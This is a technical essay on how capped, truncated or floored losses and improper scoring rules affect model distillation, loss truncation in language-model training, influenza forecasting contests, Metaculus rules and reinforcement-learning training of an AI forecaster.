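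The small student trained on 12 sampled tokens matched the full distribution's log loss of 2.75, with an ECE of 0.8%. With an average of only 2.4 tokens, the log loss was 2.77 and the ECE was 1.0%. But the sampling probabilities matter. When the program drew tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary and corrected for this with weights, the estimates were so noisy that training failed. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses a hybrid that keeps the largest probabilities exactly and samples from the rest, and its estimates are also correct on average.

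### When the program rescales the student too

Many distillation programs rescale both the teacher's and the student's top K probabilities to add up to 1 before comparing them. This gives the conditional loss, with the same ties. It doesn't push the other tokens' probabilities to zero, but it doesn't push their total toward the right value either. In the example, a student that assigns 20%, 12.5% and 7.5% to the three tokens, and 60% to the rest, has the same loss as one that copies the teacher exactly.

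| Treatment of tokens outside the top K | Their total in the best report (teacher: 20%) | Division among them |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | None |
| Left out, with the student rescaled too | Anything | Anything |
| Combined into one extra item | 20% | Anything |
| Sampled at random | 20% | The same as the teacher's |

In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion. Their loss used only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens and ignored the total probability of the rest. The teacher gave those other tokens 2.2% of its probability. The student ended training at 7.8%, while a student trained on the teacher's full distribution ended at 4.7%. The gap between student and teacher doubled during training for the first student and shrank slightly for the second.

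Most practical recipes also include the ordinary log loss on the text itself, which does penalise a wrong total. When Khanbayov and Kurban added it, the two students ended with 5.4% and 4.7%, a much smaller difference than before. Storing more tokens also reduced the gap from the teacher. Without the extra loss, the final gap was 27.9 percentage points with 16 tokens, 5.7 with 256 and 0.5 with 4,096, partly because a longer list leaves out less probability.

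The consequences can be worse in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A student that puts too much probability on tokens outside the list will sometimes choose one and then have to continue from text that the teacher would rarely have written. Huang and Wei (2026) tested this in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, using lists of 16 tokens and a reverse KL loss, which averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. In all three pairs of models, the student's probability outside the list rose steadily. In one run, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20% as that probability grew from near zero to about 70%.

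Huang and Wei's remedy is to add the same extra item. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The middle column is for a method that needs less computation and compares the two models only on the token the student generated.

| Student | Top 16, both rescaled | Chosen token only | Top 16 plus one extra item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.4% | 37.2% | 38.7% |
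| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.2% | 44.3% | 44.6% |

Researchers disagree about how much the missing tokens matter in ordinary distillation, where the text is fixed. Khanbayov and Kurban list studies that found truncation harmless or helpful, and some of their own results agree. In two pairs of Qwen3 models, students trained on the teacher's 1,024 largest probabilities predicted text slightly better than those trained on the full distribution. In a pair of Gemma 3 models, they did clearly worse. The Gemma teacher typically left 1.2% of the probability outside the list and the Qwen3 teachers about 0.05%, which may explain the difference, although five pairs of models are too few to be sure. Changing the pair of models affected the student's accuracy more than increasing the list from 64 tokens to 1,024.

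Another option is to store the teacher's final hidden state, the numbers it uses to compute all its logits. For Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits and 1,536 for the top 256. A program that has the teacher's output layer can then rebuild the full distribution, apart from rounding. Someone who can reach the teacher only through an online service can't use this method.

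### Under a cap, the model chooses what to drop

A capped log loss has a gradient of the same form as top-K distillation, except that the model's own current probabilities, rather than the teacher's, determine which tokens contribute to it.

Suppose item x occurs. If the model reported more than the floor ε for it, the slope of the loss for each item y is q(y), minus 1 if y is the item that occurred. If the model reported less than ε, the loss is L and small changes leave it there, so every slope is zero. Now average over the true distribution p, and let S be the total true probability of the items that the model currently reports above ε. The average slope for the logit of item y is

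- S · q(y) − p(y) if q(y) is above ε
- S · q(y) if q(y) is below ε.

These are the top-K formulas with p in place of t. Their consequences are derived mathematically, not shown by experiment, and the derivation assumes that the model can adjust each item's logit separately.

If every item's true probability is above the floor, a model that matches the true distribution has S = 1 and all its slopes are zero. The true distribution is then a local minimum, though not the global one if an item's true probability is below about e·ε. If an item's true probability is below ε, the true distribution is not a local minimum. With true probabilities of (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) and a floor of 0.01, the third item's slope at the true distribution is 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005, so training starts to lower that item's probability.

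Training doesn't push up an item's probability once it falls below the floor, so in the running example, a model that started by giving the alternative 0.5% would never learn that it happens 28% of the time. Any set of items can get stuck at zero this way, as long as all the others stay above the floor after rescaling. With three items, this gives seven local minima.

| Items still reported | Report | Expected capped loss, floor 0.01 |
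|---|---|---|
| Favourite and alternative | (0.714, 0.286, 0) | 0.678 |
| All three | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | 0.684 |
| Favourite and long shot | (0.972, 0, 0.028) | 1.381 |
| Favourite | (1, 0, 0) | 1.382 |
| Alternative and long shot | (0, 0.933, 0.067) | 3.297 |
| Alternative | (0, 1, 0) | 3.316 |
| Long shot | (0, 0, 1) | 4.513 |

Gradient descent can therefore end at a much higher loss than the lowest possible one, and which minimum it approaches depends on where it starts. It approaches slowly because the downward push on an item is proportional to the item's reported probability. For the long shot, the push is about 0.005 when the reported probability is 0.5%, but only 0.0005 when it is 0.05%. A model trained for a limited time would probably give such an item a very small probability rather than zero.

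Randomness in the training data is also a risk. If the floor is 1% and an item's true probability is 2%, a chance run of examples without that item could push its reported probability below the floor, and later examples of the item would not raise that probability again.

A model learns nothing if it starts with every item's probability below the floor. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002, so its ordinary log loss is about 10.8. If the loss is capped at 9.21, which corresponds to a floor of 0.0001, the loss is exactly 9.21 for every token and the gradient is zero. Training can begin only if the cap exceeds 10.8 or the model has first learned something under another loss.

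Real networks share parameters across contexts instead of having a separate logit for each item in each context. What a model learns from one sentence can therefore raise a token's probability above the floor in another, even if the token would stay below it in the derivation. It could equally lower the probability of other tokens.

### Capping a loss and setting it to zero

Some methods set a high loss to zero instead of holding it at L. Both versions are flat below the probability threshold, so gradient descent makes the same updates with either, but very different reports score best under the two losses.

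Suppose a program sets the log loss to zero whenever the model gave the observed token a probability below 0.001. With 50,000 tokens, a model can get zero loss every time by giving each token a probability of 0.00002. In a large domain, zeroing therefore rewards spreading probability thinly. If the program instead capped the loss at the same threshold, the same distribution would get the largest possible loss, 6.908, on every token, so capping rewards concentrating probability on fewer items.

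With only a few items, a report can't keep them all below the threshold, but it can still guarantee zero loss by treating any one of them as certain. In the running example, a forecaster who called the long shot certain would have a loss of zero if it occurred, because the report was right, and zero otherwise, because the program would ignore the outcome. The true distribution has an expected loss of 0.684. A threshold of this kind makes sense only if nobody optimises the loss itself, for instance when gradient descent starts from a good model and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump at the threshold.

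Zeroing a loss gives the same slopes as capping it, so an experiment with a zeroed loss also tests the derivation for a capped one. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. They ignored every example for which the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.1 or less. Before training, the network gave one class a probability of nearly 100% for almost any picture.

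During the first pass through the data, the average probability of each class moved towards 10%. After that, the probability of the originally favoured class rose again and those of the other nine fell. Accuracy stayed perfect for the favoured class and poor for the rest. With the ordinary log loss, all ten classes improved.

The later stage matches the derivation because examples of the nine other classes had low reported probabilities and so had almost no influence. The early stage matches less well because the examples that should have pulled the favoured class down were mostly below the threshold. The result also comes from only one network and one dataset, with a threshold equal to the probability that guessing would give.

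The slope of a loss is not always enough to predict what a network will learn. A third loss in the same experiment multiplies the log loss by q^0.7, without treating the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Whenever the correct class has a probability below about 24%, this loss pushes that probability down further. The network still learned all ten classes, but more slowly than with the log loss.

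The linear loss had a milder form of the same difficulty on CIFAR-100, where it learned slowly at first. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) attributes such underfitting to the very small weight that examples have at the start of training, which is even smaller when there are more classes.

*AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real labelling errors, includes a capped log loss among its baselines. An example whose loss stays at the cap has no more effect on the model's updates than a deleted one, although *AlleNoise* describes the method as one in which "we always use all training samples".

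### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto introduced loss truncation, the best-known method of removing high-loss examples from language model training, in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020). They wanted to stop models that summarise news from inventing facts. They checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a widely used set of articles and headlines, and found that 35% contained something the article text did not support, such as the day of the week. Those headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained unsupported facts.

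The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary log loss, because losses are uninformative at first.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that separates the worst fraction c of examples from the rest, based on the last 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above that level.

Because the threshold moves, a model can't lower its loss by spreading its probability thinly, as it could with a fixed threshold. If the model lowers the probability of every example, the threshold moves too, and a fraction 1 − c of the examples still counts toward the loss. For a single distribution, the best report assigns zero to the least likely outcomes, up to a total probability of c, and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. With c = 2%, the best report in the running example is again (0.714, 0.286, 0).

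Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with total variation distance, which also determines how well an ideal judge could tell the model's output from the data. Pinsker's inequality is no help if the model gives zero to anything in the data. They prove that after removing any fraction c of the data,

(distance from all the data)² ≤ ½ KL(remaining data, model) + 2c + c².

Suppose a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and assigns zero probability to the rest. The KL divergence from the full data is infinite, while the new bound limits the distance to √0.21, or about 0.46. The actual distance is 0.10. Removing a fraction c of the data moves the distribution by at most c, so the triangle inequality gives a tighter limit of c plus the square root of half the KL divergence between the remaining data and the model.

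This is an advantage over a fixed cap, which can remove nearly all the probability when there are many items. But the bound holds whichever examples are removed, and it measures the distance to the data, including their errors, so it doesn't show that the removed examples were bad. Whether they were depends on whether high loss is a good sign of an error.

Removing high-loss examples seems to have made generated headlines more accurate. Kang and Hashimoto report that people rated their model's headlines as more factually accurate than those from the other methods, and as accurate as the headlines in the data.

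For stories, though, removing high-loss examples made the results worse. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write a story from a title, using either the ordinary log loss or loss truncation, which removed the 10% of examples with the highest loss. With truncation, the length of the stories fell from 511 to 384. The stories also overlapped less with human stories, repeated themselves more and scored lower on Mauve (45.4 against 56.4), which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing.

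Ji and colleagues attribute the short stories to the method summing the loss over each story's tokens, which tends to give long stories high losses even if every sentence is good. Suppose half the stories have 250 tokens, half have 750, and the loss per token is the same. Removing the 10% of stories with the highest loss then removes only long ones, which lowers their share from 50% to 44% and the average length from 500 to 472 tokens. The average would fall further if the data included a few very long stories. In the same paper, loss truncation slightly improved German-to-English translation and headline writing, where the outputs are short and the input largely determines them.

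Verine and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms. They show that loss truncation, like GOLD, favours precision over recall.

### Telling errors from rare outcomes

A token can have a high loss because it is wrong, because many tokens would have been reasonable, or because the model has not yet learned enough. In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to separate these cases by using the model's whole predicted distribution. They measure its distance from a distribution that puts all probability on the observed token, and ignore tokens for which this distance is too large.

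Suppose a model gives the observed token a probability of 1%, so the log loss is 4.605. The Euclidean distance between the model's distribution and one that puts all its probability on the observed token depends on where the other 99% goes. If the model gives 99 other tokens 1% each, the distance is 0.995. If it gives one other token the full 99%, the distance is 1.40. A threshold of 1.3 would remove only the second example. An untrained model spreads its probability widely, so its distances are all close to 1, below the threshold, and it can learn from all the data from the start.

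The square of this distance is the Brier loss, so the method removes examples with a high Brier loss instead of a high log loss. In a translation test with 60% of the sentences removed, it scored 0.88 BLEU points higher than removing the sentences with the highest log loss, and 2.43 points higher than removing sentences at random. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale.

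However, the filter still depends on the outcome, so it can teach a false distribution. If a model correctly gives one token 98% and another 2%, the distance is 1.39 whenever the second token occurs. With a threshold of 1.3, the filter would drop every such occurrence, and training would push the correct 2% towards zero. When the model is rightly confident, a single example isn't enough to tell a mistake from a rare event.

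The same caution applies to the fine-tuning experiment in which Li, Qiu and colleagues skipped every token with a probability below 20%. Most tokens in the mathematics data still counted because the models already gave them a higher probability, but on the word puzzles the rule would have removed nearly all the training data.

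## What has this done in forecasting contests and in AI forecasters?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest, in almost every season since 2013. For several seasons, teams reported probabilities for seven targets: the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season would begin, the week it would peak, and the illness share at the peak. The score was the natural logarithm of a reported probability, so higher was better and zero was perfect. CDC truncated scores at −10 to avoid minus infinity. Bracher, Ray and colleagues note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the truncated score is not proper.

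### How much could the truncation distort?

A score of −10 is a loss of 10, which corresponds to a probability floor of exp(−10), or about 0.000045. A team could therefore gain by reporting zero for an outcome with a true probability below about 0.00012, or one in 8,100.

Teams divided the illness share into bins 0.1 percentage points wide. Covering shares from 0 to 13%, for example, takes 130 bins, so the bound N·e·ε limits the dropped mass to 1.6%. Extending the bins to 100% would raise the limit to 12%. The week of the peak has at most 52 possible outcomes, so its limit is 0.6%.

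The gain from misreporting was even smaller. Assigning one outcome zero probability raises the expected score by less than the floor, so even doing this for a hundred or more of the 130 bins would raise it by less than 0.006.

CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an undated statement of the rules, gives a score of −10 only when the logarithm is undefined, that is, when the credited probability is exactly zero. Taken literally, a probability of 0.00001 would score −11.5, so a team would do better to report zero. The best report is the same as under a cap, because the best report under a cap already gives exactly zero to every outcome it drops.

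Under the same rules, a forecast scored −10 if its probabilities added up to more than 1.1. If CDC didn't rescale totals of 1.1 or less, a team could have raised every probability by 10% and gained 0.095 whatever happened. That gain would be about 16 times the most it could get from the truncation with 130 bins.

### Pooling neighbouring bins

FluSight also used a "multibin" score until the 2018/19 season, and this change mattered much more. The score was the logarithm of the total probability given to the bin that occurred and its neighbouring bins. In CDC's example, a team gives the season a 20% chance of starting in week 44, 30% in week 45 and 10% in week 46. If it starts in week 45, the team scores ln 0.6 = −0.51.

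Supporters argued that this measured accuracy that matters in practice. It also made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the illness data.

However, pooling counts each reported percentage point for three different weeks, so the credited probabilities add up to 3. Dividing them by 3 gives a blurred forecast, in which each week's probability is the average over that week and its two neighbours. The multibin score equals the ordinary log score of this blurred forecast plus ln 3. Since the log score is strictly proper, the team expects its best score when the blurred forecast matches its beliefs. It can usually get closer to that match by submitting a forecast sharper than its beliefs.

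*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. An honest report scores ln(2/3) = −0.405 if the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and zero if it comes in week 4, averaging −0.270. A forecaster who claims to be certain of week 4 scores zero in all three cases. The table shows this example and three others.

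| Beliefs about weeks 2 to 6 | Best report | Expected score, honest | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

Under the multibin score, the best report can give zero probability to the most likely outcome, whereas a cap only rewards giving zero to the least likely ones. In the last row, the forecaster believes the peak has a 60% chance of coming in week 2, but gets the best expected score by giving week 2 zero probability and week 3 91%.

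### Re-optimising real forecasts

Bracher then tested the strategy on real forecasts from a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that had performed well for several years. He treated the team's national forecasts for the 2016/17 season as its beliefs, calculated the report that would get the best expected multibin score under each forecast, and scored both the original forecasts and these reports against what happened. For illness shares, the score pooled the observed bin with the five bins on each side.

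| Target | Original forecasts | Re-optimised forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness share, one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season begins | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Week of the peak | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Illness share at the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The score improved for all seven targets. For forecasts one week ahead, the change is equivalent to raising the typical credited probability from 74% to 83%, without any new information about influenza. The re-optimised forecasts of illness shares were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. The test covers only one team and one season, and the seven targets all depend on the same epidemic, so their results are not independent.

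Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But forecasters often choose the model settings that score best on past seasons, which could distort their forecasts without their noticing.

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the multibin score in their own evaluation of FluSight forecasts, replied to Bracher's criticism by discussing which scores are useful in public health. An official may not care whether illness peaks at 4.3% or 4.6% of visits. Bracher suggested judging forecasts by a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and reporting more intuitive measures alongside it. A contest could also use wider bins with fixed boundaries. The log score would remain proper for those bins' probabilities, although it could still seem unfair when the outcome falls near a boundary.

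### FluSight's later score

Bracher and Reich later wrote the guide to interval forecasts with Ray and Gneiting. It explains the weighted interval score, a loss for forecasts that consist of a median and several ranges. For a range meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the loss is the width of the range plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If a team gives an 80% range (α = 0.2) of 40 to 90 hospital admissions, the loss is 50 when the outcome falls inside the range. If there are 100 admissions, the miss of 10 adds 10 × 2/0.2 = 100, so the loss is 150. The full score combines the losses for all the ranges with the error of the median.

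The weighted interval score is proper and never infinite, so it needs no truncation. Unlike the log score, it depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on about 60 cases with a narrower one centred on about 80. If 190 cases occur, the log score favours the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. The weighted interval score favours the second (a loss of 87.8 against 103.9) because its ranges are closer to 190.

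CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used the weighted interval score as its main measure. It describes comparing models by the geometric mean of their losses, but only an ordinary sum or average is guaranteed to keep a proper loss proper. Suppose an honest forecast has a loss of 1 every week, while a bolder one has a loss of 0.25 in half the weeks and 2 in the other half. The bolder forecast's ordinary average is worse, at 1.125, but its geometric mean is better, at 0.71. It is unclear how much this matters for real influenza forecasts.

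### Rules on a public forecasting site

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, limits the probabilities that forecasters can report, instead of limiting the loss. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes/no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. The worst possible score it lists for an eight-option question implies the same 0.1% minimum. As under the RAND researchers' rule for tests, only forecasters whose beliefs fall outside the limits have to misreport them.

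For questions with a numerical answer, the site adds a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast, which keeps the loss below about 4.6. This resembles mixing the forecast with a uniform distribution that has a weight of 1%, so a forecaster could gain slightly by exaggerating before the mixing. The best forecast to submit would differ from the true distribution by only about 1% in total variation.

Metaculus also had to avoid an accidental filter. It averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and some questions can end early only if the answer is yes, such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030. Suppose a question can stay open for ten days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening and can happen only on day five. If the site averaged only over the days before the question ended, the first day's forecast would count for a fifth of the score after a yes and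 a tenth after a no. Yes would then have twice the weight of no, and the best first-day forecast would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, instead of the true 20%. Metaculus prevents this by counting the days after an early ending as zeros in the average, so the first day always counts for a tenth.

Metaculus tournaments have a kind of cap on losses. A forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, but anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Someone who expects a total of zero can therefore gain by gambling. If they make extreme forecasts that are equally likely to bring a total of +10 or −10, their expected squared score, counting a negative total as zero, is 50 instead of zero. Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters near zero have a small incentive to do this, but says that the scheme is effectively proper for the top quarter if there are enough independent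 questions.

Some contestants respond to such incentives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who said they had structured their answers to maximise their chance of winning.

### Training an AI forecaster with a floored reward

AlphaBet, the forecasting system that Ye and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a language model by reinforcement learning. The model searches a news archive and then assigns probabilities to events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Once the outcome is known, a program computes a reward from these probabilities. The available rewards include the negative Brier loss and the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, where any probability below 0.001 is raised to 0.001.

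The floor makes the log reward improper. Ye and colleagues prove this with two outcomes, one of which has a true probability below the floor. Compared with reporting that probability, reporting zero gives the same reward if the outcome occurs and a slightly higher one if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.0005, the expected gain is about 0.0005.

The model would probably struggle to learn such a small advantage from rewards that range from −6.9 to 0. Its instructions also tell it never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain.

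Ye and colleagues tried both rewards, with and without dividing them by their spread. The table gives the results after the same amount of training, with log scores converted to losses. Unusable answers got the worst possible loss.

| Reward | Divided by spread? | Brier loss | Log loss, floor 0.001 | Unusable answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log, floor 0.001 | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |
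| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Log, floor 0.001 | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |

Without the division, the model trained with the Brier reward did slightly better on both measures, including the log loss. This is weak evidence about the floor, because the two rewards also differ at probabilities well above it. The other model's ten extra unusable answers account for about 0.017 of the 0.027 difference in log loss.

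In the main runs, which used the Brier reward, training reduced the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on the test set, from the Forecast-Dojo benchmark. The Brier loss's weakness on rare events can change which forecaster looks better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that each have a 50% chance of a yes and 50 that each have a 5% chance, scored by the squared error of the probability given to yes. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but answers 50% on all the others has an average loss of 0.125. One who answers 5% on all the 5% questions but cuts the loss on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, with an average of about 0.10.

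### Floors and gaps in the tests

Ye and colleagues also applied the 0.001 floor when they compared the model's log score with the human crowd's on the same date. A Forecast-Dojo test question has about eight outcomes on average, so any advantage of a false report over the true one would be less than 0.008. Training narrowed the model's gap behind the crowd from 0.726 to 0.399, a far larger change. The floor could still affect the ranking of two inaccurate models, because it limits the penalty for assigning zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

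The Brier loss on FutureX, the second benchmark, omits answers from which the program can't recover usable probabilities. A model that produced malformed answers mainly on hard questions would score better than it should. Forecast-Dojo avoids this problem by giving such answers the maximum loss.

Another gap may have affected OpenForecaster, a rival training method that Ye and colleagues reproduced. Its reward covers only the model's chosen answer and its confidence. The confidence part is proper, but it doesn't train the model to estimate how likely the other answers are. On Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among those answers. If the true probabilities are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and the model correctly reports 50% for the first answer, the test scores its forecast as (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The expected Brier loss is then 0.08 higher than it would be for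 the true probabilities.

OpenForecaster's Brier loss on this benchmark was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. On FutureX, which used a different answer format, its loss was 0.583, better than the untrained model's 0.612. These results fit the explanation, though Ye and colleagues point to OpenForecaster's fewer searches as another likely cause (8.3 tool calls per forecast against 12.4).

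### Dividing rewards by their spread

In the earlier table, dividing rewards by their spread did far more damage than the floor. This division is a standard part of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, 16 in this case. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

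Subtracting the average preserves the expected direction of training, but dividing by the standard deviation can distort it, because the rewards usually vary more after some outcomes than after others. Suppose half the forecasts give an event 85% and half give it 95%. Under the log reward, the standard deviation is 0.056 if the event happens and 0.549 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers gives the first outcome about ten times as much weight as the second.

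Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, training then pushes the forecasts towards a distribution proportional to p(x)/σ(x), where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome x occurs. (The program adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) This is the same formula as for a loss with outcome-dependent weights. If the event's true probability is 90%, the target becomes

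(0.9/0.056) / (0.9/0.056 + 0.1/0.549) = 98.9%.

The target also moves as the model learns. With two outcomes and forecasts that differ only slightly, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If a model correctly reports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, training pushes it towards 81 to 1. Once it gets there, the target is 729 to 1. This continues towards certainty for any event with a true probability above one half, under both the Brier and log rewards.

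With more outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. The derivation assumes that every forecast in a group uses the same evidence, but in practice each comes from its own search.

In the experiments, the division made the models too confident and raised the Brier loss by about 0.09 under either reward. With the Brier reward, the 121 unusable answers could account for about half of that increase, but with the log reward, the models trained with and without the division gave nearly equal numbers of unusable answers. When Ye and colleagues compared only the questions that both models had answered properly, the division still worsened both losses significantly. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the most likely answer was right, did not differ significantly, so testing accuracy alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

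### Scoring an agent's confidence

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, an AI agent reports at every step how likely it is to complete its task. Under the study's two-sided clipping at 0.000001, a false report never scores better than the true probability, but the limit still affects the size of the results. In 201 runs of customer-service tasks, the agent mostly reported confidences near 90%, 95% or 100%. Its average log loss was 5.66 higher than that of a forecast that always gave the overall success rate. After the researchers recalibrated the agent's confidences to match how often it succeeded, its loss was 0.008 lower than that forecast's. A report of 100% on a failed run gets a loss of 13.8 under this clipping but would get only 6.9 under Metaculus' limits, so limits like those would have made the 5.66 gap considerably smaller.

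The study also tested two bounded losses, the Brier loss and one that gives most weight to decisions at low probabilities. In one test, on an online shopping task, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The researchers compared scoring only the finished runs with scoring both groups and counting the stopped runs as failures. The table shows the effect on an overconfident measure, which averaged about 70% and was based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

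| Loss | Finished runs only | Stopped runs included as failures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.526 | 4.594 | 82% |
| Brier | 0.309 | 0.427 | 38% |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.0066 | 0.0090 | 37% |

For the other four measures, which averaged about 38%, including the stopped runs lowered all three losses. The bounded losses therefore moved in the same direction as the log loss, but were less sensitive to overconfidence. But when the researchers artificially hid the ends of runs on a question-answering task, the log and Brier losses fell slightly while the third rose slightly.

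Counting stopped runs as failures is an approximation. The researchers resumed 87 stopped runs on the question-answering task several times each, and on average 24% of the continuations succeeded. A loss that counts all stopped runs as failures rewards an agent for predicting its probability of succeeding within the step limit, which is lower than its probability of succeeding eventually.

### Wrong answers and caution at the extremes

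Limits on extreme forecasts can also protect a forecaster against wrongly recorded answers. AlphaBet's training questions came from Polymarket, where *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions repeated mistaken or disputed outcomes. The paper also mentions an error rate of 1–5% in a set of automatically generated questions.

Its example uses yes/no questions with evenly spread true probabilities and a fraction η of the answers reversed. The best limit for clamping forecasts away from 0 and 1 is then 2η/(1 + 2η), and the gain over reporting the true probabilities is 2η − ln(1 + 2η), or roughly 2η². If 1% of the answers are wrong, the best limit is 1.96% and the gain is only 0.0002. The log loss is still proper for the recorded answer, and reporting that answer's probability gains 0.0004.

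The gain is small here because few questions have extreme probabilities. Suppose instead that every event has a 0.1% chance of happening and 1% of recorded answers are wrong. The recorded answer is then yes about 1.1% of the time. The expected log loss is 0.077 for reporting 0.1%, 0.063 for clamping to 1.96%, and 0.060 for reporting 1.1%. The gain from clamping is about 70 times as large as before. But a reader who took 1.1% as the chance of the event would overestimate it elevenfold.

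Random errors also weaken the incentive to report false zeros under a cap. If 1% of yes/no answers are recorded wrongly, neither recorded answer can have a probability below 1%. Under AlphaBet's floor of 0.001, reporting zero improves the expected score only when the probability is below about 0.27%, so a forecaster who knew the error rate would have no reason to report zero. With eight outcomes, if the 1% of errors is spread evenly over the seven wrong answers, an impossible outcome is recorded only about 0.14% of the time, and reporting zero for it can still improve the expected score.
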